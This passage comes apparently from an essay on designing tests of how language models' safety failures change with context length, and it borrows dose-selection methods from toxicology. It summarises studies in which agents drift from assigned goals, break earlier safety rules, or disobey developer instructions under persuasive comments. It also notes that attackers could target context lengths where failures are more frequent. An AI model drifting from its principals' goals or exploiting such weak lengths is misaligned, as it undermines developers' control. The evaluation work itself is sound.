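| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

A one-turn test would have missed most of these failures, which is a strong reason to run longer tests. But the measure is cumulative, so it would have risen even if the risk per turn had been falling. If we treat every run that has not failed as still in progress, GPT-4o's risk per turn among ongoing runs is 5% at the first turn, about 2.2% for the next three, 1.7% for the four after that and 0.9% for the rest of an average run, which lasts 14.7 turns. Some runs had already ended safely, so the true risk at later turns is higher, and we can't tell from the table whether it rises or falls.

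Asif and colleagues also examined 16 unsafe runs. None failed in the first four turns, and half had failed by turn 11. These runs can't be typical of every model, since half of GPT-4o's failures happened within four turns.

The simulated user further complicates the comparison because it adapts to the agent's previous response. GPT-4o failed in 22% of runs with this adaptation and 11% without it. In later turns, the agent therefore has a longer context and also faces pressure better tailored to its responses.

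*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) runs the same 180 scenarios with limits of four and ten turns. The unsafe rate rose from 43.3% at four turns to 49.4% at ten, a net increase of 11 scenarios. It rose from 62.9% to 80.0% in long-horizon instability, which covers errors that build up over many steps, and from 30.9% to 35.5% across 14 other categories combined, where individual changes were small or inconsistent. The totals imply that the rate in the one remaining category, objective drift, did not change. This comparison can't show a bend in the unsafe rate either, because it has only two limits and counts any failure along the way.

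A falling hazard also doesn't guarantee that a long run is safe. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that break a safety rule they received many turns earlier, without anyone pressuring them. The rate was 11.5% with GPT-5.5. The paper proves that a violation is certain to happen eventually if the hazard stays above a sequence of numbers whose sum is infinite, which is possible even when the hazard keeps falling.

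Whether every run eventually fails therefore depends on how fast the hazard declines. If the hazard at step t is 10% divided by t, its sum over all steps is infinite. About 53% of runs will have failed by step 1,000 and 76% by step 1 million, and all of them will eventually fail. If the hazard is 10% divided by t², the sum is finite and no more than 16% of runs will ever fail. Both hazards start at 10% and fall at every step, so a tester who sees only the first few steps could easily confuse them.

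### Goal drift with a fixed history

Researchers can deal with survivorship by letting every run continue after a violation, or by starting different models from the same history. Two experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal, use these designs.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 12 requests per run, shuffled so that later steps weren't systematically harder. Runs continued after a violation. The agents were told to follow a rule, such as favoring speed over extra security checks, while the code's comments contained arguments against it. In that condition, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 0% at the first step to 100% by the ninth. With ten runs, 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, but the rise is still very large.

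In this case, the agents violated the developer's instructions by making the code more secure. When the rule was to favor security and the comments contained arguments for speed, the agents rarely broke it. A growing context can therefore make an agent less obedient without making its work more dangerous. The number of persuasive comments also grew with the number of steps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Saebo and colleagues left refused requests out of the score, so a change in refusals could alter which steps they counted.

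In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had agents manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages urged them to put the environment first. Every model they tested except GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and asked them to take over. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

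This design nearly combines the strengths of padding and real runs. Every model receives the same realistic record of an agent at work, so the length of the history doesn't depend on the behavior of the model being tested. The results also show how much the history's content matters, since many models that stayed on course after 30 steps of their own mostly sound decisions did not after 30 steps of another model's bad ones.

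In another version, the agents had to pursue an environmental goal for either 16 or 32 steps and then switch to profit. Most models showed more drift after the longer phase, which Menon and colleagues take as a sign that context length may matter. But the longer phase could also raise the drift score without any change in the agent's behavior, because the score is the share of the fund in the wrong investments, and many models put new money into the right ones but failed to sell what they already held. If such an agent invests the same amount at every step and never sells, its drift score ten steps after the switch is 16/26, or 62%, in the short version and 32/42, or 76%, in the long one.

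Drift also does not always keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from a user's instructions leveled off over many turns, and that simple reminders of the goal made them settle at a lower level.

A full context window may not be what causes failures in some very long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, discusses Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that broke down, and these rarely recovered, but the breakdowns did not clearly correlate with when the context window filled up.

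## Choosing which context lengths to test

Published results disagree about the context lengths at which failure rates rise and fall, and some of those lengths are probably different for newer models. Testers therefore have to choose which lengths to test on a new model before they know how its failure rate varies with length. Toxicologists have the same problem when they pick doses for an unstudied chemical, and some of their methods apply here.

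### What carries over from toxicology

A tester can give a model the same requests at every context length and see which ones it starts or stops refusing. Toxicologists usually can't do this with doses, because they give each animal only one, so comparing doses also means comparing different animals.

Model responses are also much easier to get than test animals. OECD's *Chronic Toxicity Studies* (2018), a guideline for animal studies that normally last a year, calls for at least 20 rodents of each sex at each dose. According to *An Integrated Experimental Design for the Assessment of Multiple Toxicological End Points* (Manservisi, Babot Marquillas and colleagues, 2016), testing one chemical for cancer, long-term toxicity and effects on reproduction can take up to 3,680 animals if researchers run the studies separately. With 3,680 model responses, a tester could try 334 requests at each of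 eleven context lengths, and could repeat the whole test the next day.

Repeating a request adds less information than testing a new one. If a tester runs n requests m times each, and the results for the same request have a correlation of ρ, the nm responses give as much information as nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 60 requests, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 responses give only as much information as 100 independent ones. Writing new requests takes more work than repeating old ones, but it gives a better estimate of the failure rate.

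In other respects, toxicologists have an easier task. A large dose of a chemical costs little more to give than a small one, but processing a million tokens costs about a thousand times as much as processing a thousand. Toxicologists can also use what they know about receptors and metabolism to judge which curves are plausible, while nobody has a comparable theory of how refusal depends on context length. Each model also needs its own curve, because a new version may have different safety training and keep its abilities at longer context lengths.

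### How far apart the lengths can be

Suppose a product accepts inputs from 1,000 to 1,024,000 tokens, a range of ten doublings. If neighboring test lengths are s doublings apart, any failure window at least s doublings wide will contain at least one of them. A window that contains no test length must fit between two neighbors, so it is narrower than s doublings.

Tests at 1k, 32k and 1,024k leave gaps five doublings wide. Suppose a model fails only in a window two doublings wide, such as 40k to 160k, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in the tested range on a log scale. The window's lower end can be anywhere from 1k to 256k, a span of eight doublings. The window contains 32k only if its lower end is between 8k and 32k, a span of two doublings, so there is a 25% chance that a test falls in the window. With six lengths, each four times the last (1k, 4k, 16k, 64k, 256k and 1,024k), at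 least one test always falls in the window.

More generally, if the tests divide the range into m gaps of s doublings each, they land in a randomly placed window of width w, where w is at most s, with probability

(m − 1)w / (ms − w).

| Width of the failure window | Example | 3 lengths | 6 lengths | 11 lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 40k to 57k | 5% | 21% | 47% |
| 1 doubling | 40k to 80k | 11% | 44% | 100% |
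| 2 doublings | 40k to 160k | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 doublings | 40k to 320k | 43% | 100% | 100% |

Toxicologists use similar spacing. The OECD says that twofold to fourfold intervals (one to two doublings) often work well. It prefers adding another dose group to leaving gaps of more than about sixfold to tenfold, and wants researchers to justify any gap larger than tenfold. The gaps in the three-length test are 32-fold. That test would also have too few groups to meet Lagarde and colleagues' minimum for judging a non-monotonic curve, which is four including the control.

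Spacing the lengths evenly in tokens would be a mistake. Six such lengths from 1k to 1,024k would be about 205k apart, so none would fall between 1k and 206k, where most ordinary work happens. They would also use more than twice as many tokens as the six lengths above.

The log scale assumes that failure windows are wider in tokens at long lengths than at short ones. Some published curves fit this. With Kim and colleagues' essay padding, Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate exceeded 10% at every tested length across four doublings. But in one of their other datasets, Llama-3.1-70B's rate rose sharply within less than one doubling, near the end of its context window. Other models may also change quickly there, so it makes sense to space the last few lengths more closely.

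### What the extra lengths cost

Lengths between the shortest and the longest add surprisingly little to the cost. Here is the number of input tokens for each request.

| Lengths tested | Input tokens per request | Compared with 1,024k alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1k, 32k and 1,024k | 1,057k | 1.03 times |
| Six, each four times the last | 1,365k | 1.33 times |
| Eleven, each double the last | 2,047k | 2.00 times |
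| Twenty-one, half a doubling apart | 3,494k | 3.41 times |

When each test length is double the one before, the shorter lengths add up to slightly less than the longest. A tester who already plans to run the full window can therefore add every shorter length in the series while processing less than twice as many tokens in total. If computation grows with the square of the length, as some of it does in standard models, running all eleven lengths takes only about a third more computation than running the longest alone.

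At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, 60 requests at each of the eleven lengths would cost $614, half of it for the requests at 1,024k. Grading and output cost extra. Agent tasks can cost far more, because the model may process its whole context again at every step. A 20-step task that starts with a million tokens of padding could use over 20 million input tokens.

### How many requests each length needs

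Even when a test falls inside a failure window, the model may happen to handle every request safely. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n different requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% failure rate and 60 requests, this chance is about 95%.

By the same formula, if a model has no failures in n requests, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n. Sixty requests without a failure rule out rates above 5%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. At a context length of 1,024k tokens, 3,000 requests would use about 3 billion tokens.

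A rule that a model must have no failures would reject many acceptable models. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 1% and a model fails on 0.1% of requests at every length. If it is tested with 300 requests at each of eleven lengths, it has a 96% chance of failing at least once, assuming the responses are independent. A single failure is therefore a good reason to examine that length more closely, but it is weak evidence that the model is unsafe there.

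### More lengths with fewer requests at each

A tester with a fixed number of requests has to choose between testing a few lengths thoroughly and testing many lengths lightly. Toxicologists have traditionally preferred a few doses. According to *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*, by the UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT), animal studies often limit the number of doses to maximize statistical power at each one. COT (2026) recommends designing future studies with multiple dose levels instead of large numbers of animals in only a few groups.

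The case for more doses depends on how researchers analyze the results. To find a NOAEL, the highest dose with no observed harm, they compare each dose group with the control group, so every group has to be large. They can instead fit one curve to all the groups and read off the benchmark dose, the dose at which the curve reaches a small, preset effect. Slob (2014) argues in *Benchmark dose and the three Rs. Part II* that researchers who use benchmark doses can spread the same number of animals over more doses without losing precision, and that badly placed doses would force them to repeat fewer studies.

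Simulations support this. In *A Statistical Evaluation of Toxicity Study Designs*, Slob, Moerbeek and colleagues (2005) generated data from four invented dose-response curves and compared designs with the same total number of animals. When they placed the doses using the true curves, the number of groups made no particular difference. When they spaced the doses evenly, as someone who did not know the curve would, designs with only four groups did badly on an S-shaped curve. In some of these designs, three of the four doses fell on the curve's flat part, and the fitted curve overestimated the benchmark dose.

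The advantage had a limit, because designs with more groups were more likely to miss the effect when measurements varied a lot between animals. Slob and colleagues suggest six groups as a compromise. In the smallest studies, with 20 animals in total, around 30% of simulations found no effect.

Their results also depend on monotonicity, since every curve they generated or fitted was flat or moved in only one direction. Under that assumption, data from each dose group add to the evidence about the others. If a model's failure rate can rise and fall anywhere, 60 requests at 16k provide little evidence about its failure rate at 64k.

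However, testing more lengths makes a failure window easier to find, even if the tester fits no curve. The next table compares dividing 660 responses evenly among three, six or eleven lengths, assuming that the model fails on 5% of requests inside the window and none outside it.

| | 3 lengths | 6 lengths | 11 lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests at each length | 220 | 110 | 60 |
| Total input tokens | 233 million | 150 million | 123 million |
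| Chance of seeing a failure, window of 2 doublings | 25% | 99.6% | At least 95% |
| Chance of seeing a failure, window of 1 doubling | 11% | 44% | 95% |
| Highest failure rate consistent with a clean result at one length | 1.4% | 2.7% | 4.9% |

The eleven-length test is much better at finding windows than the three-length test, and it costs about half as much because it runs fewer requests at the longest length. But a clean result at any one length is weaker evidence.

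A tester can give each request its own set of lengths. With 60 requests, the first might run at 1k, 2k, 4k and so on, the second at about 1.01k, 2.02k and 4.05k, and the last at almost 2k, 4k and 8k. Each request's lengths double at every step, so the tester can compare its results across lengths, and together the requests cover the whole range with no large gaps.

Staggering the lengths helps most with narrow windows. Eleven fixed lengths have only a 23% chance of placing a test in a window a quarter of a doubling wide, while staggered lengths always place about 15 of the 60 requests there. If the model fails on half of the requests in that window, a tester using staggered lengths will almost certainly see a failure. If it fails on 5%, the chance of seeing one is 54%, compared with 22% for fixed lengths. Staggering uses about a fifth more tokens than fixed lengths do, including a test of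 every request at the full 1,024k.

### Designs that assume a curve

Statisticians can also calculate the best doses to test for a particular purpose. In *Optimal Experimental Design Strategies for Detecting Hormesis*, Dette, Pepelyshev and Wong (2011) did this for hormesis, in which low doses have the opposite effect from high ones. For example, water fleas exposed to waste water may produce more young than usual at low concentrations and fewer at high ones. In *A web-based tool for designing experimental studies to detect hormesis*, Casero-Alonso, Pepelyshev and Wong (2018) explain the method and apply it to two formulas for this kind of dose-response curve.

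The researcher chooses a formula μ(d, θ) for the average response at dose d and guesses the values of its parameters, θ. For an inverted U, the researcher then tests whether the slope at dose zero, μ′(0, θ), is greater than zero. The best design for this test estimates that slope with the smallest variance. For one of the formulas, that design uses concentrations of 0, 2.7, 8.9 and 12.5, which receive 35.5%, 44.1%, 14.8% and 5.5% of the observations, so nearly 80% of the observations are at the two lowest concentrations.

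The savings can be large when the formula is right, the guessed parameters are close to the true ones, and random errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance at every dose. In the 2010 discussion version of their paper, Dette and colleagues report that their designs often performed far better than the one used in a real study of birth defects.

Pass-or-fail results violate the last of these, because their variance depends on the failure rate, but a tester can fix that by using a logistic model. The formula is a bigger problem. An upward slope at dose zero is evidence of a bend only because the formula makes the curve come down later. A model whose failure rate kept rising to the longest input would also have an upward slope at the start. The design also puts very few observations at the high end, where some models' failure rates rise sharply.

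Choosing a design to suit the wrong formula can waste most of the data. Statisticians compare designs by their efficiency, and a design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many observations as the best one to do equally well. In one of Casero-Alonso and colleagues' examples, the best design for the wrong formula has an efficiency of only 10% to 13%. The standard waste-water test, which spreads its observations equally over a control and four concentrations, each about double the last, has an efficiency of 61% in the same case. A series of doublings is never the best design, but here it needs only about a fifth as many observations as the design chosen for the wrong formula.

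*Optimal designs for discriminating between dose-response models in toxicology studies* (2010) proposes maximin designs, which maximize the lowest efficiency across a list of possible formulas. They protect a researcher only if the true curve resembles one on the list, and a list of smooth curves would not include a curve with a narrow failure window.

Another solution is to estimate the curve's shape first. Cui, Collins and colleagues (2025) tried this on sea urchin embryos in *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?*. They tested doses that were evenly spaced or chosen by an expert, fit a curve to the results, and used it to calculate the doses for a second round. The calculated doses often estimated the curve no better than evenly spaced ones. One reason was that the sea urchins' genetics shifted between experiments, so doses based on earlier animals did not suit later ones. A tester who chose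 context lengths using results from an earlier version of a language model would run the same risk.

### When a smooth curve helps

Fitting a smooth curve makes better use of the data if the failure rate changes gradually. Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests at all eleven lengths and the tester runs 60 different requests at each. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points for an estimate from one length and 0.5 for an estimate from all 660 responses. A curve can also show a slow rise too small to see between any two neighboring lengths.

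But the same averaging can hide failures confined to a narrow range of lengths. Suppose the model fails on 12 of 60 requests at 32k, a rate of 20%, and on none at the other ten lengths. An ordinary least-squares parabola fitted to the eleven rates, with length on a log scale, peaks at 4.1%. A straight line fitted the same way is flat at 1.8%. If the highest acceptable rate is 5%, the model passes at every length according to either curve, including 32k.

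Toxicologists can miss a real effect in a similar way even when they don't fit a curve. Slob and colleagues point out that when one dose has a significant effect and the next higher dose does not, researchers often dismiss the first result as a coincidence and conclude that the chemical has no effect.

A tester can avoid this by using the fitted curve to estimate gradual trends and choose further lengths to test, and the actual counts at each length to decide whether the model passes. A large difference between a count and the curve is a reason to run more tests near that length.

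### A two-stage procedure

In the first stage, the tester tries lengths across the whole range and notes any that look suspicious. In the second, the tester sends new requests at those lengths to check whether the suspicions are right. The numbers below assume a maximum acceptable failure rate of 1%.

1. Set the range from deployment data. The shortest length is the shortest input that the product ever sends to the model, which may be 10k or more for an agent with long instructions and many tools. The longest is the most that the product allows, even if few people use it. Toxicologists likewise take human exposure into account, and Manservisi and colleagues suggest testing many chemicals at the highest doses that people actually encounter.

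2. Add any lengths where the system itself changes. OECD advises researchers to consider doses where metabolism changes or the body's defenses become overwhelmed. The equivalents for a model include the length at which the product starts to summarize or cut earlier text, and the limits of the lengths used in safety training.

3. Use the same requests at every length and keep their position fixed. A request in the middle of the input moves farther from both ends as the input grows, so it is simpler to put every request at the end, then repeat part of the test with the requests at the beginning.

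4. Cross length with padding type, so that every type of padding appears at every length. Three useful types are blank text, documents related to the request, and records of real agent work. With 60 requests, eleven lengths and three types, this takes 1,980 responses and 368 million tokens. If the failure rate changes direction with only one type of padding, length alone is not the cause.

5. Use several different texts for each type of padding. Slob and colleagues warn that animals at the same dose may share a cage, so a problem with the cage can look like an effect of the dose. A single odd document shared by all the requests at 32k could do the same. To keep the content similar across lengths, the tester can make each shorter text from the part of the longer one that is closest to the request.

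6. Record refusals, completed harm and capability separately, and include harmless tasks of similar difficulty to measure capability. Check the grader against responses labeled by people at several lengths, since its error rates can change too.

7. Run the first stage and mark every length with at least one failure as suspicious. Also mark sudden changes in refusal or capability, even if no harmful response occurred.

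8. Add lengths around the suspicious ones. For a failure at 32k, the next tests would be at about 23k and 45k, half a doubling away on either side. If the model passes at 16k and fails at 32k, three more tests, each halving the remaining gap on the log scale, can place the edge of the window to within about 9%, provided there is only one edge and each result is clear.

9. Confirm the suspicious results with requests and padding that played no part in the first stage.

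In LongGuard, Chen and colleagues used much of this design, testing each length with each position and type of surrounding text. They tested each passage with both types of text but seem to have drawn a separate sample of passages for each length. They can therefore compare the two types of text very precisely, but a comparison between two lengths also reflects chance differences between the samples.

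The second stage needs new requests because the first stage selects lengths partly by luck. With 33 combinations of length and padding, a few will probably have more failures than their true rates would predict. Rerunning the same requests at those lengths would show whether the failures repeat, but would overestimate how often the model fails on other requests.

The tester also has to correct for the number of second-stage tests. Suppose four combinations are suspicious and each gets 300 new requests. The simplest way to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% is Bonferroni's correction, which divides the 5% by four. The tester then flags a combination only if a true failure rate of 1% would produce at least that many failures less than 1.25% of the time. With 300 requests, the threshold is eight failures. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would reach it about 98% of the time.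 The tester should write down the correction and the number of requests before the second stage begins.

Declaring the model safe at every tested length requires no correction for multiple tests. If every length must pass its own test at 95% confidence, the chance of wrongly declaring the model safe is at most 5%, because any unsafe length has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, the 60 requests of the first stage are too few to establish a failure rate below 1%, so every length that matters for the decision needs about 300 new requests with no failures, including lengths that looked safe. Testing all eleven lengths with one type of padding takes 614 million tokens.

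One to seven failures in 300 requests don't show whether the true failure rate is above or below 1%. A larger sample makes an inconclusive result less likely. With 1,000 requests, four or fewer failures are enough to show that the rate is below 1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass this test more than 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a test of 300 requests that allows no failures.

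To claim that the failure rate falls again after a peak, the tester also needs to run new requests at a longer length in the second stage, so that a test for a change of direction can compare the two lengths. Deciding whether the model is safe doesn't require this claim, because a confirmed failure at 32k matters whatever happens at 128k.

If the first stage produces no failures at any of the eleven lengths, the tester can conclude only that the model probably has no failure window that spans at least a doubling of context length and has a failure rate of 5% or more throughout. This conclusion applies only to requests and padding like those in the test.

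### Sampling from real traffic

Some developers may prefer to grade a random sample of real conversations. The sample contains the lengths, documents and requests that people actually use, in the right proportions, and it may include kinds of failure that test designers would not have thought of. This is the better method for estimating how often a model currently does harm.

Random sampling is much worse at covering rare lengths. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request, and 1% of those conversations are longer than 128k tokens. To find 60 of these long harmful conversations, the developer would need a random sample of about 6 million. An automatic filter could pick out the harmful ones, but the guardrails in Chen and colleagues' study missed most of the harmful passages in the longest inputs. A filter with the same weakness would leave out most of the long conversations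 the developer was looking for.

A more basic problem is that people can change the lengths they use. The table gives an invented model's failure rates and the lengths of the harmful requests it receives.

| Context length | Share of harmful requests | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8k | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45 points |
| 8k to 128k | 9% | 6% | 0.54 points |
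| Above 128k | 1% | 1% | 0.01 points |

The overall failure rate is 1.0%, so the model would barely meet a 1% limit on a random sample of requests. If attackers discovered that it fails more often between 8k and 128k tokens, they could send all their requests at those lengths, and the rate would rise to 6% without any change to the model. Chemical testing doesn't have this problem, because people rarely seek out the most harmful dose. A new product may also attract longer inputs than the old one, and there is no traffic to sample before its release.

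Sampling the same number of conversations from each range of lengths would keep rare lengths from being undersampled, where enough conversations exist. It would not show whether length causes the failures, because people who send 100,000 tokens make different requests than people who send 100. A developer might not need to know the cause to block a release, but would need to know it to predict whether shortening the inputs would reduce failures.

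The two methods work better together. Real conversations, with private information removed, can supply the range of lengths and realistic padding for the controlled test, which can measure the failure rate at each length. The developer can estimate the overall rate by averaging these rates, weighted by each length's share of harmful requests, and can update the estimate whenever people's use of the model changes. If the estimate differs greatly from the rate in a random sample of real conversations, the test is probably missing something about the requests or documents people use.
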